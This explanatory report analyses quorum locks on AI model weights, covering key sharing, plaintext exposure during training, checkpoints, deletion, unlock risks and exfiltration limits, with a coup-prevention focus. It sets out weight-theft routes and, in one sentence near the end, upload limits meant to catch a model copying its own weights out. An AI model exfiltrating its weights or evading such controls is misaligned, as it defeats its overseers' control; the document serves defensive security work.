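# Plaintext exposure of AI weights in training, fine-tuning, updates and after a single unlock

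## How a quorum lock on model weights works

A quorum lock encrypts an artificial intelligence model so that no single person can run it. Several people or institutions each hold a piece of the key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate before any computer can read the model. Banks and armed forces have long applied similar rules to vaults and weapons. Writers on AI governance have proposed the lock for very capable models. It would also suit models that control armed machines, where one person or faction could otherwise command automated force alone. Encryption protects the model in storage, but ordinary software can train, run or modify it only in readable form, known as plaintext, and anyone who copies the plaintext no longer needs the key holders.

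### Weights, and why a copy is as good as the original

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its weights, and the code that runs them. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the training data. To run the trained model, software turns an input into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer by layer, and interprets the result as text, an image label or a steering command. The layout of these operations is the model's architecture, which takes up little space compared with the weights.

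Nothing in a model's weights ties them to a building or an owner. A copied file holds the same bits, so the same arithmetic gives a model with the same abilities. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the policy research organization RAND found that to use the weights without restriction, someone who has them needs only enough computing power and the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. It put the cost of running a leading model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly notes that a thief gets the capabilities without doing the research that produced them. The owner also cannot recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in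 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Suppose a force relies on two models. The central model plans and coordinates from a data center. It has 400 billion weights, which fill 800 gigabytes (GB) at 2 bytes per weight. This size is realistic, since the largest models of 2025 had hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). A smaller model with 8 billion weights, or 16 GB, runs on board each vehicle or drone. Seven officials hold shares of the key, and any five of them can unlock the models, an arrangement written 5-of-7.

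The on-board model is easier to steal than the central model. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, the 16 GB on-board model takes about thirteen seconds to copy, and the 800 GB central model takes about eleven minutes. RAND's analysis assumes that frontier models are large and that their size makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. That assumption holds reasonably well for the central model but not for the on-board model, which fits on a cheap memory card.

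### Two keys and a quorum

The lock uses two keys, in a pattern that engineers call envelope encryption.

1. A computer generates a random data key, typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The computer encrypts the data key under a second key, the wrapping key. It stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights and erases the bare data key.
3. The seven officials hold the wrapping key as seven shares. Nobody keeps it whole.
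4. To unlock the model, five officials use their shares to unwrap the data key, and a computer then decrypts the weights into its memory.

In *CryptoTensors*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a working file format that roughly follows the first two steps. Their software encrypts each tensor (one block of weights) under its own random data key, wraps all the data keys under one master key, and signs the file's header so that tampering can be detected. The header stays readable, so existing software can index the file and load parts of it. Their threat model assumes an attacker who has the entire file and every available tool, but not the keys. Under that assumption, the owner can post the file publicly. The format has no quorum. It relies on a trusted key server, whose protection Zhu and colleagues leave out of scope, and each authorized user gets access to the master key. A quorum lock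 uses the shared wrapping key in place of that master key.

The lock uses two keys instead of one mostly for practical reasons. When an official leaves office, the others can create a new wrapping key and re-wrap the 32-byte key without re-encrypting 800 GB of weights. However, the old shares still open any surviving copy of the old wrapped key, so a change of holders takes full effect only if those copies, or enough of the old shares, are destroyed.

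### Sharing the key

The standard way to split a key is a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Take a 2-of-3 lock whose secret is the number 9. All arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 13. The dealer, the computer that sets up the shares, picks a random slope, say 6, and forms the line f(x) = 9 + 6x. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

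- Holder 1 receives f(1) = 15, which leaves 2.
- Holder 2 receives f(2) = 21, which leaves 8.
- Holder 3 receives f(3) = 27, which leaves 1.

Suppose holders 1 and 3 want to recover the secret. Lagrange interpolation gives each of them a multiplier that depends only on who is taking part. Holder 1's multiplier is 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2, and holder 3's is 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2. Modulo 13, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 7, because 2 × 7 = 14, which has remainder 1 when divided by 13. The multipliers therefore become 8 and 6. Multiplying each share by its holder's multiplier and adding the results gives 8 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 22, which is 9 modulo 13, the secret.

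Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. For each of the thirteen possible secrets, exactly one slope gives a line through holder 1's point, and the dealer was equally likely to have picked any of those slopes. More computing power therefore would not help holder 1 guess the secret.

A 5-of-7 lock works the same way, with a curve in place of a line. The dealer hides the secret s in a polynomial of degree four, f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴, modulo a prime large enough to hold a 256-bit key, and hands out seven points. Any five points determine the curve, but four leave every value of s equally possible. Any of 21 groups of five can therefore unlock the model. Any three officials can block an unlock by refusing, and if three shares are lost, the wrapping key and every model that depends on it are permanently lost. Raising the threshold makes collusion harder, but it also makes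 lockout more likely because fewer refusals or lost shares are enough to prevent an unlock.

### Rebuilding the key or never assembling it

Five officials can use their shares in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal.

The simple way to combine the five shares is to send them all to one computer, which works out the wrapping key and uses it to unwrap the data key. If the computer's operator, or malware on it, keeps a copy of the wrapping key, the quorum no longer controls access to any model wrapped under that key, including later versions that the officials have not yet approved. The dealer is a similar weak point, because it knew the wrapping key before splitting it into shares.

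Threshold decryption avoids both problems. Each official computes a partial result from the wrapped data key and a private share, and sends only that result. One common design builds on ElGamal, an older public-key cipher, and hides the data key behind a mask equal to cˢ, where c is a number stored with the wrapped key and s is the secret. An official with share sᵢ sends back c raised to the power sᵢ. In the small example, where exponents also wrap around at 13, holder 1 sends c² and holder 3 sends c¹. The combining computer applies the same multipliers as before, this time as exponents: (c²)⁸ × (c¹)⁶ = c²², which equals c⁹. It can now remove the mask without ever having held the secret, 9. With numbers of realistic size, computing the secret from the mask is infeasible. A matching public key lets anyone wrap a new data key without the officials' help, so only unlocking needs the quorum.

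The officials can also create the key jointly, without a dealer. *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (Aloufi, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes schemes in which participants add their public keys into a joint one while the matching secret key stays divided among them. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which three sites jointly fitted a survival model to lymphoma data. Each site in turn contributed to a joint public key and kept its own share of the secret key, and reading any result required a partial decryption from all three. The fitted coefficients matched an unencrypted calculation to within about two parts in a trillion. Because this was a 3-of-3 arrangement, one absent site would prevent decryption, whereas a 5-of-7 lock tolerates two absences.

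Threshold decryption protects only the wrapping key. The computer that loads the model still ends up with the complete data key and the complete weights in plaintext.

### What the lock is for, and who has proposed one

A coup normally needs many people to go along with it, and a government that hands much of its force to machines loses that safeguard. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that no one person should control too many fully autonomous weapons. It suggests either putting small groups of weapons under different officers or letting large groups act together only on orders that several people have approved, with more approvals for larger changes of objective. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point similarly calls for a human to authorize any irreversible strike and for the system to stop if no authorization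 arrives.

Both are checks on orders, built into the software and the chain of command around the model. A faction can avoid them by copying the weights and running them with its own software. A quorum lock on the weights is meant to prevent this. Even if the faction seizes the data center and every disk in it, the 800 GB of encrypted weights stay unreadable until five of the seven officials cooperate.

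The closest published proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), addresses a different danger, defection by the United States. It describes a project in which nine founding countries build artificial general intelligence together. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founding member, and decryption would need the agreement of two thirds of them, or six of nine. Without this lock, the United States might take full control of the data centers once the system exists. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes in the project but would count as one member of nine for decryption. The note is labeled work in progress, gives little engineering detail, and does not make clear whether the "parts" are parts of the key or of the encrypted weights.

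Other proposals put the quorum somewhere else:

- **Release of a trained model.** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt weights during training and an outside body controls the decryption keys. A more advanced version would require several parties to authorize release jointly. The paper concedes that none of this stops misuse inside the laboratory that trained the model.
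- **Rules built into chips.** Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose tamper-proof chips that encrypt weights before they leave and let only approved devices decrypt them. A quorum of states could set the rules, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would require enough pre-specified stakeholders to approve any change. Petrie and colleagues call the use of such chips in drones more speculative, because someone could swap the chip out when a conflict starts.
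- **Work on weights inside a laboratory.** Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, ask for two authorized people to approve sensitive operations on weights, enforced by split keys or an approval workflow.
- **Everything the model reads or writes.** *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum post, would keep a model encrypted even while it runs and require m of n key holders for any readable input or output. Destroying enough shares would then shut the model off. One commenter replied that a physical switch with several keys does nearly the same job. The post's defender answered that a physical switch does nothing about stolen weights, and conceded that the scheme needs extreme amounts of computation.

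None of these is a design for locking the weights of a model that controls armed machines. No published design for this has been found, though one could still exist, especially a classified one. The example above therefore combines standard parts, and no armed force is known to use such a lock.

### When the weights have to be readable

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest (stored on a disk), in transit (moving over a network) and in use (being computed on by a processor). As Aloufi and colleagues explain, conventional encryption protects data at rest and in transit, but a computer must decrypt the data before computing on it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* gives the usual advice to organizations that deploy a model, which is to encrypt its weights at rest and in transit and to restrict who can reach them. Its deployment controls don't include encryption for weights in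 use.

To multiply an input by a weight, a processor needs the weight's actual value, and an encrypted weight looks like a random number. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that they were not yet mature enough for the scale and speed required to serve a model. In ordinary practice, then, every stage of working with a model requires plaintext weights.

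| Stage | What the software does with the weights | Where plaintext exists |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reads and rewrites all of them, over and over | Memory of the training cluster, and saved copies unless the team encrypts them |
| Evaluation | Runs the model on test inputs | Memory of the test machines |
| Compression | Reads the full model and writes a smaller or coarser one | Memory of the machine doing the work, for both versions |
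| Serving | Reads them for every output | Memory of the data center, or of each vehicle or drone |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished model further on new data | Memory of the fine-tuning machines |
| Update | Replaces or alters the installed weights | Memory at the developer's end and again on the receiving machine |

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues lists training, serving, fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings as tasks that need direct access to weights, and confines them to isolated parts of the network. It also calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and memory of AI chips, because data there is unencrypted during computation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, states that protection should in principle cover every stage from data collection onward, though it describes the finished weights as attackers'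 likely first target.

A compression job may expose the plaintext weights for hours, while a model in service can keep them in memory for months. The on-board model also keeps them in a machine that an opponent may capture. An update can be encrypted in transit but still needs plaintext at both ends. Training produces the weights in readable form before there is a finished model for the seven officials to lock.

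## The copies that training leaves behind

Training builds a model through a long series of small corrections to its weights. For each correction, the software runs the model on some examples, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly. All three steps need the weights' actual values.

### One training step

Suppose a model has only two weights, a = 3 and b = 2. It multiplies its input by a, then by b. For an input of 1, the correct output is 5.

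1. **Forward pass.** The software multiplies 1 by 3 and the result by 2, which gives 6. The output is too high by 1.
2. **Gradient.** A weight's gradient measures how quickly the error score (here, half the squared error) rises as that weight rises. For b, it equals the error times the number that b multiplied, or 1 × 3 = 3. For a, it equals 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. The 2 in the middle is b itself, because a affects the output only through b.
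3. **Update.** The software subtracts a small fraction of each gradient, here a tenth. That makes a 2.8 and b 1.7, and the output becomes 4.76, which is closer to 5.

The first part uses both weights, the second uses b again, and the third reads the old values and writes new ones. Encrypting the weights between steps would add little protection, because the next step starts by reading them, and a large run has tens of thousands of steps or more.

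Real training systems also keep more than one number per weight. In a standard setup, which combines 2-byte and 4-byte numbers and uses an update rule called Adam, each weight takes up 16 bytes of memory:

| What the system keeps for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Working copy, for the forward pass and the gradients | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| Master copy, for the updates | 4 |
| Running average of past gradients | 4 |
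| Running average of their squares | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Training keeps the master copy because 2-byte numbers are coarse. In the most common 2-byte format, a weight just above 1 can only change in steps of about 0.008, so a much smaller update would be lost to rounding.

For the central model, with its 400 billion weights, the training state comes to 6.4 terabytes (TB), eight times the size of the finished file. The on-board model needs 128 GB. An AI chip with 80 GB of memory can hold only a small part of the central model's state, so it takes at least 80 such chips to store it, and developers use thousands to finish in reasonable time. Meta trained a model of almost exactly this size, Llama 3.1 405B, on up to 16,384 chips. Although no single chip holds the whole model, this does little for secrecy when one developer runs all the chips and its software regularly collects the pieces into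 a saved copy. (Splitting a model among parties who don't trust each other is a different technique.)

### Checkpoints and other copies

Developers save copies, known as checkpoints, because hardware fails. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training, or about one every three hours. Without a recent checkpoint, each interruption could have erased days of work.

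In 2022, the international research collaboration BigScience trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 chips and saved a checkpoint every three hours. A full checkpoint took up 2.3 TB, while the weights alone took up 329 GB. That is about 13 bytes per weight for a full checkpoint, a little less than the 16 above because a checkpoint can leave out the gradients. At the same ratio, each checkpoint of the central model would take up about 5.2 TB. The BLOOM run lasted nearly four months, long enough to produce more than 900 checkpoints. Storing all of them would have taken about 2,000 TB, which is why developers usually delete most checkpoints.

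Someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need the whole checkpoint. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will keep just 4 bits (half a byte) of each weight, since models compressed this way still perform decently. This shrinks the central model to 200 GB and the on-board model to 4 GB. The thief doesn't need the last checkpoint either, because with one saved every three hours, the latest is never more than about 0.1 percent of a four-month run behind the current weights.

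Further copies arise in the ordinary course of work:

- **Backups.** Storage systems duplicate files automatically, often to another site, and may keep old versions after someone deletes the original.
- **Evaluation.** Test teams load checkpoints onto their own machines, during training as well as after it.
- **Interpretability.** RAND notes that popular software for studying a model's inner workings, and for debugging, requires full access to the weights.
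- **Compression.** Engineers who prepare a model for a drone may produce dozens of smaller versions before they choose one, and each version is a usable model.
- **Working copies.** A researcher copies a checkpoint to another server for an experiment and forgets to delete it.

RAND lists leftover checkpoints and forgotten temporary copies among the ways weights could end up outside a developer's main security system. It found no publicly known theft of weights by this route, but other kinds of data have leaked in similar ways. Attackers got into a less secure part of Uber's systems that held backups of user data. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, as much as 47 copies of the central model. The data included backups of employees' workstations and was exposed through an access token that granted more access than its creator intended.

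Encryption protects the checkpoints only as well as the key system controls who can decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a developer that keeps its encrypted weights and keys with the same cloud company. Someone who took over the developer's administrator account there could grant themselves permission to decrypt the weights.

### Whom a later lock binds

The main argument against locking a model after training is that the lock doesn't restrict anyone who already has one of these copies. The real threshold is therefore the smallest number of people who could together get the weights by any route. If one engineer with a copy is careless or disloyal, a lock that needs five of seven keyholders can in practice be bypassed by one person.

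An engineer with the on-board model on a memory card commands nothing, since the drones and the data center belong to someone else. The training team's copies are therefore most dangerous in combination with control of the machines. A general who already has the drones needs the weights and a way to install them. The lock alone would require the general to win over five officials, but if the developer has a readable copy, one well-placed employee or an order to the company may be enough. RAND's analysis mostly concerns foreign spies, but it cautions that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. An attempted coup could involve the same kind of pressure, and RAND's list of possible attacks includes a military takeover.

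Another reply is that old copies lose value as the officials approve better models. This helps more against a rival who needs the best system available than against a faction that only needs last year's drones to fly and shoot.

The lock still works against everyone who never had a copy. It stops an officer who seizes only encrypted disks, and a later government that inherits the machines without the developer's cooperation. How much more protection it adds depends on how many people could read the weights before they were locked and whether anyone still can.

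### Who can read the weights inside a developer

No AI company appears to publish a count of the people who can read its weights. The closest thing is a set of targets from RAND, which defined five security levels, each meant to resist stronger attackers than the one before. At level 2, the whole of the relevant development team may have access. RAND doesn't count insiders among the threats at this level, although it calls them one of the biggest risks there. Level 3 is the first that should stop insiders, and it caps access by type:

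- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through a system that limits how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed argued that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

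The output limits protect the central model much better than the on-board one. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out 1 GB a month. At that rate, one researcher would need nearly seventeen years to steal the 4-bit central model, and fifty working together would need four months. A single researcher could steal the 4-bit on-board model in four months. RAND acknowledges that rate limits may become untenable if much smaller models become dangerous, and a model that steers an armed drone is arguably such a case already.

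Current company commitments on insiders are weaker than RAND's level 3. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is the set of protections it applies to its most powerful models. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the security part of this standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders. Until then, the security part had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic had earlier published plans it called non-binding to require several people to approve access to weights, make that access temporary, and give researchers tools that work without direct access. These measures would all make casual copying harder, but the company doesn't claim they would stop a skilled employee.

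Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a much stronger rule to the whole industry. Under this rule, once AI can do the work of top research teams, developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The controls should extend to the chief executive. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by insiders. Its safety roadmap of October 2026 sets a target of January 1, 2027 for this monitoring and July 1, 2027 for a broad hardening of its internal systems against theft and tampering.

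The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended RAND's level 2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. A model at level 2 would have no specific protection against insiders.

Monitoring can deter employees from copying the weights and can identify those who do. For a quorum lock, it is a poor substitute for prevention because nobody can recall a copy once someone has taken it. These policies protect the developer from its staff, but the officials also need protection from the developer, including its management.

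### Destroying the copies

Pattern Labs and Anthropic briefly mention two ways to keep weights secret even from the company that trained them. In the first, the developer hardens the machines that train and finish the model, encrypts the result, and immediately destroys the readable weights. In the second, the developer trains the model inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. They treat both options as outside the scope of their design and don't explain how a developer would prove that it had destroyed the weights.

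Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is stored. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore distinguishes three levels of erasure in its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. Clearing overwrites data with ordinary commands and prevents recovery with simple tools. Purging should prevent recovery even by a well-equipped laboratory. Destroying also makes the device unusable, for example by shredding or melting it.

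Even clearing a drive can leave data behind. In *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues tried to erase single files from solid-state drives by overwriting them, then read the memory chips directly. Between 4 and 75 percent of a file's contents survived, because these drives write new data to a different location and leave the old data in place for a while. One drive reported that it had erased itself completely, although all its data remained. Drives have improved since then, but a success message alone is still weak evidence of erasure, so shredding is the safer choice for drives that held such important weights.

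The officials could send witnesses to watch the shredding, who could confirm that particular drives were destroyed but not whether other copies exist. In July 2013, editors at the Guardian in London destroyed computers holding files leaked by Edward Snowden while two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, watched. The newspaper had already told the government that copies existed abroad, and it continued its reporting from New York.

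Erasing keys works better for forgotten backups. If the training software encrypts every checkpoint before writing it to disk, destroying the key makes all copies unreadable at once. NIST accepts this method, cryptographic erasure, as a form of purging if the encryption was sound from the start.

A quorum lock could build on this method. The officials would publish their public key before training begins, and the cluster would use it to lock each checkpoint when saving it. But every restart from a checkpoint would need the quorum, and at the failure rate Meta reported, five officials would have to meet about eight times a day. The cluster would therefore need a temporary key for the most recent checkpoints, which the developer would destroy when training ends. The witnesses could then concentrate on one 32-byte key in a tamper-resistant device instead of thousands of drives, but a key that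 short fits on a slip of paper and is very easy to copy. The method also would not prevent someone from copying the weights from the cluster's working memory, where they are readable throughout training.

Whichever of these methods is used, an inspector can confirm that a particular device is empty, but inspecting the devices on hand can't rule out a copy elsewhere. Quantum states could in principle carry a proof of deletion, but ordinary computer files can't.

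The officials can get better evidence from the period before the deletion. At level 4, RAND would use hardware, such as cables with limited capacity, to cap all data leaving the protected machines. It suggests a cap of about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. That is 40 GB a year for the central model, so even the 4-bit version would take five years to get out. If this cap was in place from the first day of training, and guards kept drives from leaving the building, the officials would have good reason to believe that no outside copy of the central model exists, without having to trust the developer's word about deletion at other sites. The on-board model would need its own, much tighter limit, because its 4-bit version could get out in about five weeks at 40 GB a year.

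How well this works in practice is uncertain. RAND's experts also disagreed about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to have no outside connection still had about 300 unintended communications a year. Isolation also slows research. In May 2026, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, but it had not focused on physical security to match.

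The hardening and the witnesses would need to be in place before the run begins. If the officials wait until they receive the finished model to request destruction, they are months too late, because many people may already have had a chance to take a checkpoint.

### Training without a readable copy outside

Training inside an enclave avoids the need to prove that copies were deleted. The weights start as random numbers inside the protected hardware, change there during training, and leave only in encrypted form. If the hardware works as intended, the developer never has an unencrypted copy to destroy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of models with dangerous capabilities might want this protection from the start of training.

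Whether current hardware can do this for a large training run, and at what cost, is a question about enclaves in general. Enclave training also changes how developers work. When training goes wrong, researchers usually open up a checkpoint. With enclave training, they could study the model only through a narrow set of approved commands. RAND warns that seemingly harmless commands can reveal all the weights if someone uses them often enough. The officials would therefore have to approve the training software and the research tools as well as the finished model.

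### What the team could rebuild

Even if the officials get rid of every readable copy, the team still has the training data, the code and its own experience, and could train a similar model again.

This knowledge is harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's work on weights, examines how to protect the techniques behind AI models. It points out that a single training recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, and that some of the most important ideas are short enough to pass on in casual conversation. A thief with a recipe still needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it. The original team already has the data and the skills, and may have the computing power.

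Meta's figures give a good idea of the cost, because two of its Llama 3.1 models are almost the same size as the two in the example. The table uses an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used in its estimates.

| | Central model (400 billion weights) | On-board model (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to copy the 2-byte file at 10 gigabits per second | About 11 minutes | About 13 seconds |
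| Chip-hours that Meta used for a similar model | 30.8 million | 1.46 million |
| Cost of training at $2 per chip-hour | About $62 million | About $3 million |
| Time to train | About 11 weeks on 16,384 chips | About two months on 1,000 chips |

Copying the weights costs no more than a drive, so destroying the copies makes the weights far more expensive to get. It also makes the attempt much easier to notice. One person can copy a file alone, but retraining the central model takes a huge cluster for weeks, which would give the owners of the chips, the power company and many employees a chance to ask questions. Retraining the on-board model would be much harder to notice, because a military contractor could pay the $3 million out of an ordinary budget and a thousand chips would attract little attention.

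These costs apply to a team that already knows what to do, and newcomers would pay far more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, which excludes all earlier research and experiments, with outside estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A team that has already trained the locked model has done most of that research, so its cost is closer to that of the final run.

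Retraining also gets cheaper with time. The computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, according to research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If this continued, a $62 million model would cost about $8 million to match after two years and about $1 million after four, even if chip prices stayed the same. A weight lock meant to last decades can't rely on retraining costs beyond the first few years.

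The officials could slow the team by taking custody of the code and the prepared data. The raw data are harder to control, since RAND notes that developers often collect them from public sources or buy them from commercial suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge into strict compartments, so that few employees know the complete recipe. Retraining would then need the cooperation of many people, which is close to what the quorum was supposed to guarantee. This protection weakens as AI takes over research work. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. A faction with such a system and enough chips might need only a handful of people to replace the model the officials had locked.

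## What one authorized decryption gives away

The officials locked the model so that somebody could use it one day. When five of them approve an unlock, a computer decrypts the file into ordinary weights. This creates a new readable copy, even if every readable copy from training is gone.

### One unlock, step by step

Take the central model and an ordinary server, meaning one whose administrators can read anything in its memory.

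1. An operator requests an unlock and says which model it is for, which machine will run it and why. Five of the seven officials agree.
2. The five send their partial results to the server, which combines them and obtains the data key.
3. The server reads the 800 GB file from disk and decrypts it with the data key.
4. It spreads the readable weights over at least ten AI chips with 80 GB of memory each, and the model starts to work.
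5. Well-written software now erases the data key. The weights stay in memory until someone shuts the model down.

The officials take part only in the first two steps. After that, an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can keep either the weights or the data key.

The weights are bulky but ready to run. The data key is only 32 bytes long, but it is useless without the encrypted file, which usually has weaker protection than the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider ordinary cloud storage acceptable for the file, and Zhu and colleagues would allow it to be posted publicly. Both choices are reasonable while the key stays secret. But after an unlock on an ordinary server, an administrator could write down the key and later use it on a copy of the file that has been stored elsewhere for years. The officials therefore need to guard the encrypted file as well.

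Threshold decryption doesn't prevent this, because its purpose is to give the server the data key. It does limit the damage to one model, since the wrapping key never reaches the server.

For risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key service and keeping the service offline except when someone needs to decrypt the weights. These precautions help against unapproved unlocks but do nothing about what an administrator does after an approved one.

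### Why a new key does not undo a copy

Encrypting the weights W with the data key D produces the encrypted file C = Enc(D, W). An unlock gives the server D, and the server computes W = Dec(D, C). To run the model on an input x, a computer calculates an output y = f(W, x).

Suppose the officials learn that someone may have copied W. They choose a new data key D′, produce a new file C′ = Enc(D′, W), wrap D′ under a new wrapping key and hand out new shares. Anyone who copied W can still calculate y = f(W, x), because that formula uses neither the keys nor the shares.

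A toy cipher shows what the new key does achieve. The model is a single weight, 7, and encryption adds the key modulo 13. The old key is 4, so the old file contains 11. The new key is 9, so the new file contains 3.

- Someone who copied the 7 needs neither file.
- Someone who kept the old key and the old file subtracts 4 from 11 and gets 7.
- Someone who kept the old key but can reach only the new file subtracts 4 from 3 and gets −1, which is 12 modulo 13 and wrong.

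Re-encryption therefore stops only the last of these people, and only if the officials also destroy every copy of the old file.

The argument has two premises, both true on an ordinary server: the copier obtained all of W in readable form, and the copier's computer will run W without anyone's permission. Protected hardware and split models are meant to make the first premise false, and keys issued for every use are meant to make the second false.

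### What new shares can do

Officials retire, lose devices and get hacked, so an attacker might collect five shares one at a time over several years. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposes a defense in which the holders regularly replace their shares while the secret stays the same.

The 2-of-3 lock from earlier hides the secret 9 in the line f(x) = 9 + 6x, modulo 13, and its shares are 2, 8 and 1. To renew them, each holder picks a random line through the origin and sends every other holder the line's value at that holder's position. Suppose the three slopes are 4, 10 and 2. They add up to 16, which is 3 modulo 13, so holder 1 adds 3 to the old share, holder 2 adds 6 and holder 3 adds 9. The new shares are 5, 1 and 10.

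Holders 1 and 3 can check the result with the same multipliers as before, 8 and 6. They get 8 × 5 + 6 × 10 = 100, which is 9 modulo 13. The secret hasn't changed, because every line the holders added was zero at x = 0. But an attacker who stole holder 1's old share and holder 3's new one gets 8 × 2 + 6 × 10 = 76, which is 11 modulo 13 instead of 9.

An attacker now has to steal enough shares between two renewals. In an example from Herzberg and colleagues, a secret has to last five years, and weekly renewal cuts the attacker's time from five years to one week. The other officials can also remove an official by renewing their shares without that person.

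The method depends on the holders erasing their old shares, because the secret never changes and five old shares from the same week still give the wrapping key. The full guarantee, against both loss and theft of the secret, also assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the holders at any time and that the honest holders can always recover the secret by themselves. With three dishonest holders, a 4-of-7 lock can meet this condition, but a 5-of-7 lock can't because the four honest holders would be one share short.

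Herzberg and colleagues intended their scheme for secrets that the owner can't simply replace, and they give the formula for Coca-Cola as an example. Weights are similar. Renewing the shares keeps a thief from assembling the formula later, but it can't protect the formula from someone who has already read it.

### How long copying takes, and what a speed limit buys

The earlier figure of eleven minutes for copying the central model is for a link of 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, copying the model's 6.4 trillion bits takes 7.4 days.

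| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central model, 2 bytes per weight | 800 GB | 11 minutes | 7.4 days |
| Central model, 4 bits per weight | 200 GB | 2.7 minutes | 1.9 days |
| On-board model, 2 bytes per weight | 16 GB | 13 seconds | 3.6 hours |
| On-board model, 4 bits per weight | 4 GB | 3 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Data key | 32 bytes | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

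A slow connection gives defenders time to notice a theft and cut it off. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary" limits on traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights. The company's security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who has taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. A longer Anthropic report adds that the company may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

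By February 2026, Anthropic was describing its weights as "multi-terabyte" and claimed only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. It also relies on them to help catch a model that tries to copy its own weights out. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the limits were still among the ten controls listed in Anthropic's report that August, but the public version redacts caveats on six of them. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the actual limit, so outsiders can't calculate how many days it would delay a theft.

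Before Anthropic's announcement, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* had argued that such limits are relatively simple to enforce and take advantage of how large the weights are. It predicted that a company's most powerful model would, over its lifetime, send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data than the model contains. If so, a thief would need a noticeable share of all that traffic to copy the weights out.

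A company can't set the limit below what its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 forum post, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 terabyte. A limit just high enough for customers would therefore delay a thief by about a day. One commenter put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes, which makes the delay between a couple of hours and ten days. Another pointed out that if a thief used the entire allowance, every customer request would fail and somebody would notice. The thief can safely use only the spare capacity, so the real delay is probably longer than these estimates.

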